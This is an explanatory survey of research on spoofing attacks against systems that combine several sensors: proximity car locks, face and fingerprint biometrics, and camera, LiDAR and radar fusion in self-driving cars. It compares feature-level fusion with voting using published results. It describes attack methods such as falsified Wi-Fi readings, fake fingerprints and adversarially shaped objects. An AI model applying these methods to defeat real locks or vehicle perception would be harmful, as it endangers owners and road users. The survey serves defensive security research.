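A thief who knows which rule the lock uses will choose the attack to suit it, falsifying Wi-Fi against the pooled classifier or any two sensors against the vote. The obvious pair is Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which the team could falsify together. Voting therefore protects against a thief who can falsify only one reading, but gives almost no protection against one who can falsify two.

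This protection comes with more false rejections when there is no attack. The vote wrongly rejected 12.0% of phones that really were nearby, compared with 1.4% for the pooled classifier. At those rates, the vote would lock an owner out about one time in eight instead of one time in 70.

### Temperature, humidity, gas and altitude

The four physical sensors were less accurate, and with them voting did worse than feature-level fusion even before any attack. Voting falsely accepted 13.0% of distant phones, compared with 7.5% for feature-level fusion, and falsely rejected 14.5% of nearby ones, compared with 3.9%.

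| Falsified readings | Feature-level fusion | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8.3% | 17.0% |
| Gas | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Humidity | 15.3% | 24.4% |
| Altitude | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Gas and temperature | 13.9% | 40.1% |
| Gas and humidity | 15.7% | 57.5% |
| Humidity and temperature | 29.6% | 41.9% |
| Gas, humidity and temperature | 31.1% | 100% |

Altitude was the dominant sensor in this system, and the only one whose falsification damaged the pooled classifier more than the vote. When the attacker falsified altitude together with other readings, the pooled classifier accepted between 64.7% and 100% of distant phones. The vote accepted between 50.6% and 65.5% when one other reading was false, and 100% when two or more were.

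In this system, the team could falsify gas by hand together with temperature or with humidity, but could not falsify altitude together with any of the other three readings. For the two pairs it could falsify, the vote accepted roughly three to four times as many distant phones as the pooled classifier. Among the demonstrated attacks on the physical sensors, the vote did better only when altitude alone was falsified.

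Two false readings out of four didn't guarantee entry, so a tie evidently did not count as an acceptance. The thief still needed one of the other two sensors to make a mistake, and these sensors were weak enough that this happened in 40% to 66% of cases. When an attacker controls some of the votes, the outcome depends on how accurate the remaining detectors normally are.

### Seven sensors, and votes by group

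For the combined system, the team also tried a compromise, grouping the sensors by kind of signal: sound, radio (Bluetooth and Wi-Fi) and physical (the other four). Each group had one classifier that pooled the features of its sensors, and the three groups then voted. A thief who falsifies both radio readings therefore controls only one vote.

| Falsified readings | Feature-level fusion | Seven votes | Three group votes |
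|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 27.1% | 6.9% |
| Sound | 87.7% | 45.3% | 36.9% |
| Bluetooth | 100% | 45.8% | 36.9% |
| Wi-Fi | 12.3% | 44.8% | 35.0% |
| Altitude | 5.4% | 37.9% | 6.9% |
| Gas | 5.9% | 29.6% | 6.9% |
| Humidity | 3.4% | 29.1% | 6.9% |
| Temperature | 3.4% | 31.5% | 6.9% |
| Bluetooth and Wi-Fi | 100% | 32.0–75.4% | 36.9% |
| Sound and Bluetooth | 100% | 32.0–75.4% | over 97.5% |
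| All four physical readings | under 12.3% | 97.5–100% | 9.9% |

(The ranges in the third column cover any two sensors and any four sensors. For five or more, the published table gives 10%, presumably a misprint for 100%.)

A majority vote among all seven sensors wrongly accepted more than a quarter of distant phones even without an attack. The four physical sensors were the weakest but formed a majority, so falsifying all four beat the vote almost every time. The same attack barely affected the other two designs.

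Grouping removed that weakness and limited the damage from any single sensor to 36.9%, compared with 100% for feature-level fusion. It also wrongly rejected almost none of the nearby phones. Shrestha and colleagues consider it the most suitable of the three designs.

Still, the 36.9% rate with false sound is high for a lock, and most of it seems to come from errors by the physical group. When only the sound is false, the grouped vote accepts a distant phone if the radio group or the physical group also errs. When all the physical readings are false, it accepts if the sound group or the radio group errs, which happened in 9.9% of cases. If a fooled group always votes to accept, the radio group erred in at most 9.9% of cases, so the physical group must have erred in at least 27% even when its readings weren't manipulated. Giving these weak sensors a single shared vote helped, but that vote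 could still form a majority with the fooled sound group's.

All six combinations on the hands-on list include Bluetooth, and attacks that included Bluetooth beat the pooled classifier every time. Three of the six also include sound, and those beat the grouped vote more than 97.5% of the time. The other three leave the sound genuine, and for attacks of that kind the study gives only a range of success rates against the grouped vote, from 6.9% to 87.7%.

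Across the three systems, feature-level fusion failed when the attacker manipulated its dominant sensor, and voting failed when the attacker manipulated any majority of the sensors. The dominant sensor varied between datasets. Wi-Fi decided the outcome in the first dataset but mattered little in the combined one, where Bluetooth and sound dominated instead. A designer can't tell from the type of sensor which one a feature-level classifier will depend on, and has to test the trained classifier by falsifying its inputs one at a time.

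### Limits of the simulation

The pooled classifiers were trained without manipulated samples, so the 99.8% doesn't measure the best that feature-level fusion can do. The study didn't test a classifier trained on attacks or compare the two methods at the same false rejection rate. In the audio and radio system, the pooled classifier rejected so few owners that its designers could have made it much stricter before it became as inconvenient as the vote. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that a different threshold might have reduced false acceptances, but they wanted to test the systems as their designers had tuned them for everyday use.

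The simulated thief was also more precise than a real one. The program could falsify temperature readings without affecting humidity, which the hair dryer could not do. In the physical system, the program matched readings exactly, while the thief with the coffee cup was off by up to three percentage points. In these respects, the figures probably overstate how well an amateur would do. But the researchers improved quickly with practice, and they expect a professional to do better than they did.

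The datasets were small. The combined system had only 203 samples from distant devices, so the difference between 3.0% and 6.9% is eight samples. The physical system's 21,320 pairs all came from 207 recordings, each used in about 200 pairs, so the training and test data probably shared many recordings. Noise from such small datasets could explain small differences between the designs, but not gaps as large as 99.8% against 8.0%.

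All of the simulated attacks were break-ins, so the study gives no figures for attempts to lock the owner out.

### Later work on proximity detection

Fomichev, Maass and colleagues (2019), in *Perils of Zero-Interaction Security in the Internet of Things*, rebuilt the audio and radio system, the physical system and three others. They tested all five on more than 4,250 hours of sound and a billion sensor readings from cars and offices. Many of the devices that counted as apart were in neighbouring rooms or in cars driving close together. At its better settings, the audio and radio system had equal error rates (the rates at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 6.9% to 12.3%. The physical system's were 11.5% to 24.7%. The original studies had reported rates between about 2% and 6%. The rebuilt audio and radio system lacked GPS data and the rebuilt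 physical system lacked gas readings, but the harder locations probably explain much of the gap.

The rebuilt audio and radio system also supports the point about dominant sensors. Sound accounted for 85% of the classifier's reliance on its features in cars and 91% in offices, while Wi-Fi counted for little. The researchers suggest that Wi-Fi did so well in the original data because the testers collected that data at scattered places in two cities, and such places are easy to tell apart by their access points. A lock trained on the original data would be easiest to beat through Wi-Fi, and one trained in an office through sound. The classifiers also transferred badly between settings. One trained in cars accepted more than 44% of distant pairs in offices. No one manipulated the surroundings in these tests, so they show that the detectors are weak even without an attack.

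Researchers have also looked for a reading that is harder to fake. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that high-frequency noise near the car defeated the streamed sound, and suggested that the car could emit this noise itself. Truong, Toivonen and colleagues (2018) developed a related idea in *DoubleEcho*, which shares two authors with that study. One device plays a two-second chirp, and both devices record how the room reflects it. The same chirp produces a different echo in another room, so the thief would have to reproduce the room's echo as well as the chirp.

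The team simulated the attack by pairing chirps recorded in different rooms. The sound check from the earlier audio and radio system accepted at least 99.5% of these pairs, while the echo comparison accepted between 8.9% and 18.9%. This improvement, from a single sensor, is larger than either kind of fusion achieved against false sound in the combined system. However, false rejections rose from at most 0.5% to between 2.1% and 10.6%. The test covered only indoor devices about half a metre apart, so it is weak evidence for how the method would work on a car in an open car park.

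*Next2You* relies on how walls, furniture and people distort a Wi-Fi signal between two devices, which is harder to imitate than a list of access points. Fomichev and colleagues report error rates below 4%, even for neighbouring rooms and quiet buildings. However, they exclude attackers in the same room as the devices, so their results don't cover an attacker as close as the thief with the hair dryer, who stands beside the car.

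## Does a system that checks several biometric traits fall when one trait is faked?

The thief beside the parked car could change several readings with one act because the sensors shared the same air. Biometric traits aren't linked in this way, since a photograph that fools a face camera does nothing to a fingerprint reader. In the 2000s many engineers therefore considered systems that check several traits safer, assuming that an impostor would have to fake all of them. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010) questioned this assumption in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters* by testing cases in which an impostor fakes only some of the traits.

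A lock that checks each trait separately and opens only if all of them pass will generally resist an attacker who fakes just one. But most systems use score-level fusion, which lets a good score on one trait make up for a bad score on another. Suppose a lock adds a fingerprint score and a face score, each between 0 and 1, and opens if they total at least 1.0. An owner with a cut finger might score 0.4 and 0.7 and still get in, as the designer intended. An impostor using their own finger and face might score 0.1 and 0.3 and be kept out. But a fake fingerprint that scores 0.8 would raise the impostor's total to 1.1 and open the lock, even though the face doesn't match.

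The likelihood-ratio rule has the same weakness, since one extreme ratio can outweigh the others in the product. A fingerprint score that is 1,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors outweighs a face score that is 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. No rule makes fewer errors than the likelihood ratio when the score distributions are exactly known, as Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues note in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*. But designers estimate the impostor distributions from people who present their own fingers, and these people almost never get the high fingerprint scores that an impostor with a good fake often gets.

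### What a perfect copy achieves

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, examined systems in which one trait is successfully faked. They simulated perfect fakes by giving impostors scores drawn from those of genuine users, and made no physical fakes. According to Akhtar and colleagues, false acceptances rose dramatically whether the scores were combined by a weighted sum or by the likelihood ratio.

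In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) combined face and fingerprint scores from 517 people, using a likelihood-ratio rule set to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. A perfect copy of the face raised false acceptances to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raised them to about 70%. The fingerprint did more damage because it was the more accurate trait. In similar data, Akhtar and colleagues found that the scores of genuine users and impostors overlapped more for faces than for fingerprints, so the face check alone caught fewer of the impostors who had a fake fingerprint. Faking Wi-Fi did more damage in the car lock for the same reason.

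The second trait still gives some protection. A perfect copy scores the same as the real trait, so a fingerprint-only lock that accepts 90% of genuine users would also accept 90% of copies, compared with 70% for the fused lock. But if forgers can copy fingerprints and not faces, adding a fingerprint reader and this rule to a face-only lock would weaken it, because a fake fingerprint has no effect on a face-only lock. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, point out that a system with more traits has more places to attack. Hariri and Shokouhi (2011), in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, simulated fakes of varying quality against sum, product and Bayes rules. The fakes made the fused systems considerably more vulnerable, but those systems generally remained more robust than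 single-trait ones.

### How real fakes score

Fakes are rarely perfect copies. A gelatin finger loses some of the original's detail, and a photograph may differ from the picture on file in expression or lighting. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, a 2012 article by Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues, tested physical fakes of faces and fingerprints. It confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system that checks several, but found that assuming a perfect copy can be too pessimistic.

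Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, turned such measurements into a model that a designer can use without making any fakes. The scores of real fakes fell between those of impostors and those of genuine users, so the model mixes the two:

$$S_F = \alpha S_G + (1 - \alpha) S_I$$

Each simulated fake score $S_F$ is a weighted average of a randomly drawn genuine score $S_G$ and a randomly drawn impostor score $S_I$. The weight on the genuine score, $\alpha$, is drawn from a Beta distribution, which keeps it between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives a perfect copy, and a weight of 0 gives a fake that works no better than the impostor's own trait. The average weight is the gap between the average fake and impostor scores divided by the gap between the average genuine and impostor scores. If impostors average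 0.1, genuine users 0.6 and fakes 0.3, the average weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

An earlier version of the model used a fixed weight, but it couldn't reproduce the scores of fake fingerprints. Many of those score like a stranger's finger, while a few score nearly as well as the real one. The fitted values differ greatly between kinds of fake:

| Fake | Average weight | Standard deviation | Share of weights above 0.5 |
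|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint in alginate or one type of silicone | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| Fingerprint in gelatin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Fingerprint in latex or another silicone | 0.40 | 0.26 | 36% |
| Face from a personal photo, or a wearable mask | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Face in a printed photo taken with the person's help | 0.78 | 0.19 | 90% |
| Face in such a photo on a laptop screen | 0.91 | 0.11 | 99% |

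The perfect-copy assumption is therefore nearly right for a good photograph on a screen but far off for fingerprints, even though the owners of the fingers helped to make the moulds. The same material gave similar values across different sensors and matching programs, so a designer could plausibly reuse those values for a new system.

An imperfect fake can still get many impostors accepted. Akhtar and colleagues used a simpler model, which shifts the mean and spread of impostor scores towards those of genuine users. They set a likelihood-ratio rule to accept 1% of ordinary impostors. Once the shift covered more than 15% of the distance to genuine users' scores, the rule accepted more than half of the impostors with a fake fingerprint. Gelatin and latex fingerprints both average more than 15% in the table above, although the two models aren't identical.

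### Score rules at the same false rejection rate

Biggio and colleagues then compared ten rules for combining a face score and a fingerprint score. They tested the rules on newer fakes they had not used to build the model, including Play-Doh fingerprints and printed faces with holes cut for blinking eyes. No suitable dataset had both traits from the same people, so they paired faces and fingerprints at random and averaged the results over 25 runs. They set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between fusion methods for the car lock, where false rejection rates differed widely.

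The table gives the false acceptance rates of eight of the rules. The rates in the last column are for a mix in which half of the impostors are ordinary, a quarter have a fake fingerprint and a quarter have a fake face.

| Rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Likelihood ratio with simulated fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
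| Trained classifier with simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 9.3% |
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| Trained classifier | 0.0% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% |

All eight rules receive the same two scores, yet the worst accepts about two and a half times as many impostors as the best. The choice of rule within one level of fusion can therefore matter as much as the choice of level. The exact ranking of the rules is less certain, because the averages in the last column had standard deviations of roughly 5 to 9 percentage points across the runs. Changing the rule doesn't always help. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues tried several fusion rules on a face and iris system and found it highly vulnerable under all of them to indirect attacks,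 which target the inside of a system instead of its sensors.

The minimum rule compares the lower of the two scores with the threshold. This is the same as a decision-level vote in which both traits must pass the same threshold, so the table also compares a vote with score-level rules. The vote did worst against a single fake, although one would expect it to do best. A genuine user is rejected if either score is low, so the threshold had to be very lenient to keep false rejections at 2%. At that setting, the lock accepted 3.8% of impostors with no fake and more than half of those with a fake fingerprint.

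Requiring both traits can still work if the designer accepts more false rejections. If a fake fingerprint always passes, the impostor gets in only when the face check wrongly accepts them. A face check that accepts 1% of strangers would therefore let in 1% of these impostors, but a check that strict may also reject many legitimate users. Separate cut-offs for the two traits might also have improved the result, as they did for Daugman's strong and weak tests.

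Multiplying scores gives some of the protection of an "all must accept" rule without a hard cut-off for each trait. Suppose an owner with poor readings scores 0.5 and 0.4, and an impostor who fakes one trait scores 0.8 and 0.1. Both sums are 0.9, so adding can't separate them. The products are 0.20 and 0.08, because a score near zero pulls the whole product down. Biggio and colleagues caution that simple rules of this kind do well only when the scores have a suitable distribution.

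Three of the rules are designed to account for fakes. The extended likelihood ratio, which Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju proposed in 2009, allows for impostors who present perfect copies of a trait. It did worse than the ordinary likelihood ratio against actual fakes, apparently because they were much poorer than perfect copies. The other two rules use fakes simulated with the mixture model, at the settings for the most effective materials. They did better than their ordinary versions, although the designers had also given them the same proportions of fakes as in the test.

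Of these rules, the trained classifier is the most similar to the pooled classifiers in the car study, which were trained without attacks. Adding simulated fakes to its training data reduced false acceptances with a fake fingerprint from 42.0% to 17.9%. With a fake face, false acceptances rose from 5.5% to 19.1%, though the second figure varied enormously between runs. When the simulated fakes in the test were as strong as those in training, the classifier had the lowest weighted average of all ten rules, 14.0%, compared with 25.7% for the version trained without fakes. Training on attacks can therefore make a combined model less dependent on its best input, but the benefit depends on how closely the training attacks resemble the real ones.

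### Up to five fakes among five samples

With only two traits, there is no majority of honest samples to expose a fake. Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, used four fingerprints and one face, and replaced between none and all of the five samples with fakes. They again combined traits from different people, to make 85 artificial users. The table gives equal error rates:

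| Fakes among the five samples | Sum | Median | Filtered median with liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 2.32% | 0.87% | 0.81% |
| 2 | 5.71% | 1.20% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 7.52% | 3.91% | 1.39% |
| 4 | 10.38% | 6.74% | 1.71% |
| 5 | 12.24% | 10.03% | 1.81% |

The median's error rate rises slowly up to two fakes and more than triples when a third gives the fakes a majority, much as the theory of bounded influence predicts. But the median makes a few errors when there are no fakes, while the sum makes none. A compromise is to discard the scores far from the median and average the rest. With a narrow limit for what counts as far, this method made no errors without fakes and had an error rate of 1.03% with one fake.

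These figures somewhat understate the errors every rule would make in practice, because each equal error rate uses a threshold chosen for that particular number of fakes. A deployed system has to keep one threshold without knowing how many samples are fake.

The last column adds a liveness score for each sample, which is the estimated probability that the sample came from a living person and not a replica. The method treats each sample's matching score and liveness score as a point on a plane. It finds the location with the smallest total distance to the five points, discards any point too far from it, and averages the rest. A classifier then accepts or rejects the average. When all five samples are fake, there are no genuine samples to make the fakes look unusual, so the fall from about 10% to 1.81% must come mainly from the liveness scores.

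On their own, the liveness detectors were only about 85% accurate for faces and 84% for fingerprints. When Wild and colleagues rejected a person if any sample looked fake, the error rate was about 22%. False alarms accumulate when every detector must accept. Combining the liveness scores with the matching scores avoids this. However, the team trained the fingerprint detector on left hands and tested it on right hands from the same collection, so the results don't establish how well it would recognise a fake made from a new material.

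Two results from this experiment differ from those of Biggio and colleagues. A fake face did more damage than a fake fingerprint, with error rates of 7.33% and 1.19% under the sum rule. The fake fingerprint was only one of four here, and the face images were of poor quality. Multiplying the scores also did worse than adding them, with an error rate of 3.35% for one fake. Impostors' scores averaged close to 1 and fell as the number of fakes rose, so the scores seem to have measured difference instead of similarity. If so, one convincing fake with a score near zero pulls the product towards acceptance, however badly the other samples match. A designer therefore needs to know what the scores measure before choosing between adding and multiplying them.

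### Faces and voices made together

Both experiments paired traits at random, which treats each fake as if it were made separately. On a video call, however, an impostor can send a synthetic face and a cloned voice in the same stream. NHIMG's glossary entry *Multimodal Spoofing* describes attackers who combine such a face and voice with a forged document so that each makes the others more believable, but it gives no measurements.

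If a system scores the face and the voice separately, one generated clip can produce two high scores, enough for a majority in a vote among three traits. Giving the face and the voice a single joint score would limit the clip to one vote, just as grouping Wi-Fi with Bluetooth limited the thief who falsified both. A detector that receives both signals could also check whether the lips match the speech, which is impossible from two separate scores. That check would catch a face and a voice that someone had combined carelessly, but a program that generates them together may leave no mismatch.

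## Do vehicles resist attack better when cameras, LiDAR and radar are combined late?

A detector can check speech against lip movements because both come from the same speaker. A self-driving car can check its sensors against each other in a similar way, because they all observe the same road. Cameras record colour and texture, LiDAR (a laser scanner) measures distances and returns a cloud of points, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. A false car in the LiDAR data should have no counterpart in the camera image, but the software can detect this only if it compares the two.

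Researchers have attacked many systems that combine vehicle sensors, but few that take a majority vote. Most of the systems studied use only two kinds of sensor, so there is no majority when the two disagree. Many designs that engineers call "late" also still combine features rather than decisions.

### Early and late networks

Wang and colleagues compared an early-fusion network with a late-fusion one, both of which draw boxes around the objects they find. The early-fusion network treats the camera's colours and the LiDAR's distances as layers of a single picture. The late-fusion network joins features without using a vote.

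The team tested the networks on 202 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses objects or reports false ones. On unaltered data the early network scored 0.361 and the late one 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. The attacks made small changes to one sensor's data, either everywhere or only inside the boxes around cars. Changes inside the boxes are closer to what a sticker on a car could do.

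Both fusion networks generally withstood these attacks better than the single-sensor networks. The early-fusion network did much better than the late-fusion network when the attack covered the whole camera image, but the two did about equally well against the other attacks. Results were similar on KITTI, another driving dataset.

The gap also became small after adversarial training, in which a network learns from manipulated examples. But training on whole-image attacks cut the early network's score on unaltered data from 0.361 to 0.200, and made it less robust to those attacks unless they were very strong. It also made both networks easier to mislead through the LiDAR. Manipulating both sensors during training worked better, but the improvement was slight. Adding attacks to the training data helped the biometric classifier against fake fingerprints, but it doesn't reliably help every pooled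 model.

### Why averaging fails and comparing helps

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) came closer to comparing feature-level fusion with a vote. Its KITTI system has three inputs: a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR, and a second depth map estimated from a pair of camera images. One version joins the features of all three. Another uses a form of score-level fusion, running a separate network on each input and averaging the networks' outputs just before the final stage that draws the boxes.

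Both versions became far less accurate when the attacker manipulated any one input, even though the other two were genuine. For cars, average precision fell from more than 93% to between 1.6% and 14.3%. Attacks that the team computed against one input's network alone also worked, so an attacker doesn't need to know how the system combines its inputs.

Averaging failed because the outputs have no upper limit, so one extreme output can ruin the mean. Yang and colleagues did not test a median or a majority vote, either of which would have limited the damage.

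They instead trained a network to find the input that disagrees with the rest. This "odd-one-out" network receives the features of all three inputs and estimates four probabilities, one for each input being the manipulated one and one for none of them being manipulated. The system also has four small fusion networks. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything. The final result weights their outputs by the probabilities:

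$$z = p_1 e_1 + p_2 e_2 + p_3 e_3 + p_4 e_4$$

Here $e_1$ is the output of the network that ignores input 1, and $p_1$ is the probability that input 1 is false. If $p_1$ is 0.98, the manipulated input has almost no effect on the result. The attacks in both training and the final test targeted the whole system, including the check.

The table gives average precision for cars. In the last column, the system was told which input to ignore, so those figures show how well it would do with a perfect check.

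| Manipulated input | Joined features | Averaged outputs | Odd-one-out check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 93.6% | 90.6% | – |
| Camera image | 14.3% | 12.6% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| LiDAR depth | 1.6% | 3.2% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Stereo camera depth | 3.6% | 3.1% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

The check recovered most of the lost precision but lowered precision on unaltered data by about three percentage points. Training it took little compute because the team left the feature extractors unchanged and adjusted only about 3% of the system's parameters.

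These results are the best experimental argument for feature-level fusion, because the check works better with features than with finished outputs. Yang and colleagues also built a version that compares the separate networks' outputs, such as box positions and confidence scores. On KITTI, this version identified the manipulated input in 87% to 94% of cases, compared with 94% to 98% for the version that uses features. The gap was larger in a second task, recognising what someone is doing in a kitchen from images, motion and sound. The rates there were 41% to 55% with outputs and 73% to 89% with features, while guessing would give 25%. A majority vote would keep even less information than these outputs do, as in the example of the two fair coins.

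The kitchen task also shows that the check works well only when the inputs carry overlapping information. The sound of running water reveals little about which object a hand is holding, so a false image may not conflict with it. When one input was manipulated, the ordinary networks recognised none of the actions correctly. The odd-one-out system recognised 17% to 22%, compared with 31% on unaltered data.

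All of this assumes that there are at least three inputs and that the attacker manipulates only one. The KITTI system might not meet the second condition on a real road, since two of its three inputs, the image and the stereo depth map, come from cameras. Something that misleads both cameras could alter both inputs together, and the genuine LiDAR reading would then be the one that disagrees with the other two.

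### A camera and a radar

When a system has only two sensors and they disagree, it can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Many designs settle this in advance by relying mainly on one of them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in five camera-radar systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They blurred or distorted the camera images in eight ways and corrupted the radar data by falsifying distances, adding false points or deleting real ones.

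The table compares a strong vertical blur of the camera image with radar distances that are wrong by 200%. Each figure is relative to the same system's performance without an attack.

| System | Measure | Camera attack | Radar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision | down 25% | down 4% |
| CRN | Detection precision | down 25% | down 8% |
| RC-PDA | Average depth error | 2.2 to 2.7 times as large | 1.2 times as large |
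| Cam&mmWave | Average depth error | 5.1 times as large | 1.1 times as large |
| DORN | Average depth error | 4.3 times as large | 1.2 times as large |

Even the mildest vertical blur lowered detection precision by 20% for RADIANT and 14% for CRN, and made Cam&mmWave's depth error 3.5 times as large. By contrast, deleting 70% of the radar points lowered RADIANT's and CRN's precision by only about 3%. (RC-PDA has two sets of results for camera attacks.)

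Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' dependence on camera features. A camera image is dense, while radar returns only scattered points. The detection systems generally propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. This checks the radar against the image but not the image against the radar, so it discards false radar points that conflict with the image, but also genuine ones when the image is false. The camera dominates, as Wi-Fi did in the car lock, and attacking the radar can do little damage partly because the systems rely on it so little.

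The comparison can't show that cameras are inherently easier to attack, because a given amount of blur has no equivalent in false radar points. The study covered only one manipulated sensor at a time. It also included no system that votes, because DORN, which it classes as late fusion, joins features from separate encoders.

Zhou and colleagues propose a check that works in both directions, though they haven't tested it. Let $d_c$ and $d_r$ be the distances to an object according to the camera and the radar, and let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ be the uncertainties of those estimates. The disagreement is then roughly

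$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r}$$

If the camera measures a distance of 20 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and the radar measures 40 metres with an uncertainty of 1, the difference is about 6.7 times the sum of the uncertainties, which should raise an alarm. To find out which sensor is wrong, the system could predict the scene from the preceding moments and check which reading departs from the prediction.

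### One object that misleads every sensor

Some driving software does combine decisions. Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware run separate networks on camera and LiDAR data, then apply fixed rules to match the two lists of objects and decide which to use. Engineers like this arrangement because they can replace either network and see why the system made a decision. It has also been considered a defence against attack, since if an attacker misleads one sensor, the other can correct the error.

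Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that one object can mislead both the network that processes camera images and the one that processes LiDAR points. An object's shape affects both the image and the points, so changing the shape alters what both networks receive. The team tested slightly misshapen traffic cones, benches and toy cars in 100 recorded driving scenes, where the networks had detected the normal versions every time. Both networks missed the misshapen object in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the pair of networks.

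No rule for combining the two verdicts can recover from this, since both report an empty road.

The failures also had little to do with chance correlation. When the team gave a cone random dents of similar size, both networks missed it in only 8% of scenes, so a test on ordinary damaged cones would have revealed little of this weakness.

In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the misshapen cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical tests were more limited and did not use a complete self-driving car. On a real road, the LiDAR network detected a misshapen cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain cube. In a scale model with a real camera and LiDAR, both networks missed a small cone at 18 of 20 positions. The attack assumed full knowledge of the networks, but objects made for one pair of networks worked on other pairs about 75% of the time.

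Feature-level fusion could in principle do better. A misshapen cone still reflects light and laser pulses, so a model that combines both sets of data might detect it even if the evidence in each is weak. But Cao and colleagues didn't test such a model, and the same kind of attack could target it directly. With the best defence they tried, smoothing the input data, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

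They suggested that radar might make the attack harder, but warned that an object's shape also affects radar readings. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, later misled all three sensors with a single type of object. In tests with a real vehicle, two small objects of this type continuously hid another car from the test vehicle's perception system.

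### When false data agree with genuine data

An attacker doesn't always have to manipulate both sensors to make them agree. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) added false LiDAR points and left the camera alone. They studied three systems that use only LiDAR and five that combine it with a camera. Of those five, two use objects found in the camera image to select which LiDAR points to examine, two combine camera and LiDAR features, and one, Apollo, merges separately detected objects as it tracks them.

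When the false points had no relation to the camera image, fusion worked as its designers intended. These attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the fusion systems. A fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of the objects it reported were false even without an attack.

The team then placed the false points along the line of sight to a real vehicle. A single camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so the image of the real vehicle is consistent with points in front of it or behind it. The software can therefore match a genuine image to a false position, and may report a nonexistent car or lose track of a real one.

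This attack worked on all eight systems, whichever way they combined the sensors. In more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven of them, nearly every vehicle between 15 and 60 metres away allowed the attacker to create a false object, though one system resisted better beyond 40 metres. The method of counting favours the attacker, because a vehicle counted as vulnerable if any tested number and placement of false points succeeded. The team tested Apollo separately in a simulator, where the false object caused an unnecessary emergency stop. With real hardware, they showed only that they could control the false points while the targeted sensor stood still.

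Existing defences rarely helped. One looks for laser points that seem to pass through a solid object, and more than 99% of the attacks on the four other fusion systems got past it. Another examines the shadow that an object should cast in the LiDAR data. It stopped between 10% and 42% of those attacks, but also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. A third, LIFE, compares camera and LiDAR data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues didn't run it, but they argue it would fail because it compares them in the camera's flat view, where the false points fit. LIFE's designers had reported the same weakness.

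A consistency check can only measure disagreement. In the camera and radar example, if the attacker makes both sensors give 40 metres, the disagreement falls from 6.7 to 0. That is as low as any scene without an attack could produce, so no threshold separates the two cases. With three inputs the result can be worse, because two false readings that agree will make the correct one look false, and a system trained to exclude the outlier will then discard the only correct evidence. The attack along the line of sight is easier to defend against, because although the false points agree with the image on direction, a check that also estimates distance from the image might still catch them.

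### Recent work on consistency checks

Experiments on such checks are still scarce. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars. Only seven examined attacks on sensor fusion, and only a few examined attacks that misled several sensors together. Researchers who find a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack.

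*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) describes a check that adds the missing information about depth. It builds a scene graph, a list of objects and how they relate to one another, from each sensor's data and then compares the two graphs. In one example, an attacker moves a pedestrian in the LiDAR data farther from the car while keeping the pedestrian aligned with the camera image. A comparison in the camera's flat view finds nothing wrong, but the pedestrian's relations to other objects differ between the graphs. In another example, the check catches a van moved in the same way. These case studies show that the check can work, but not how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

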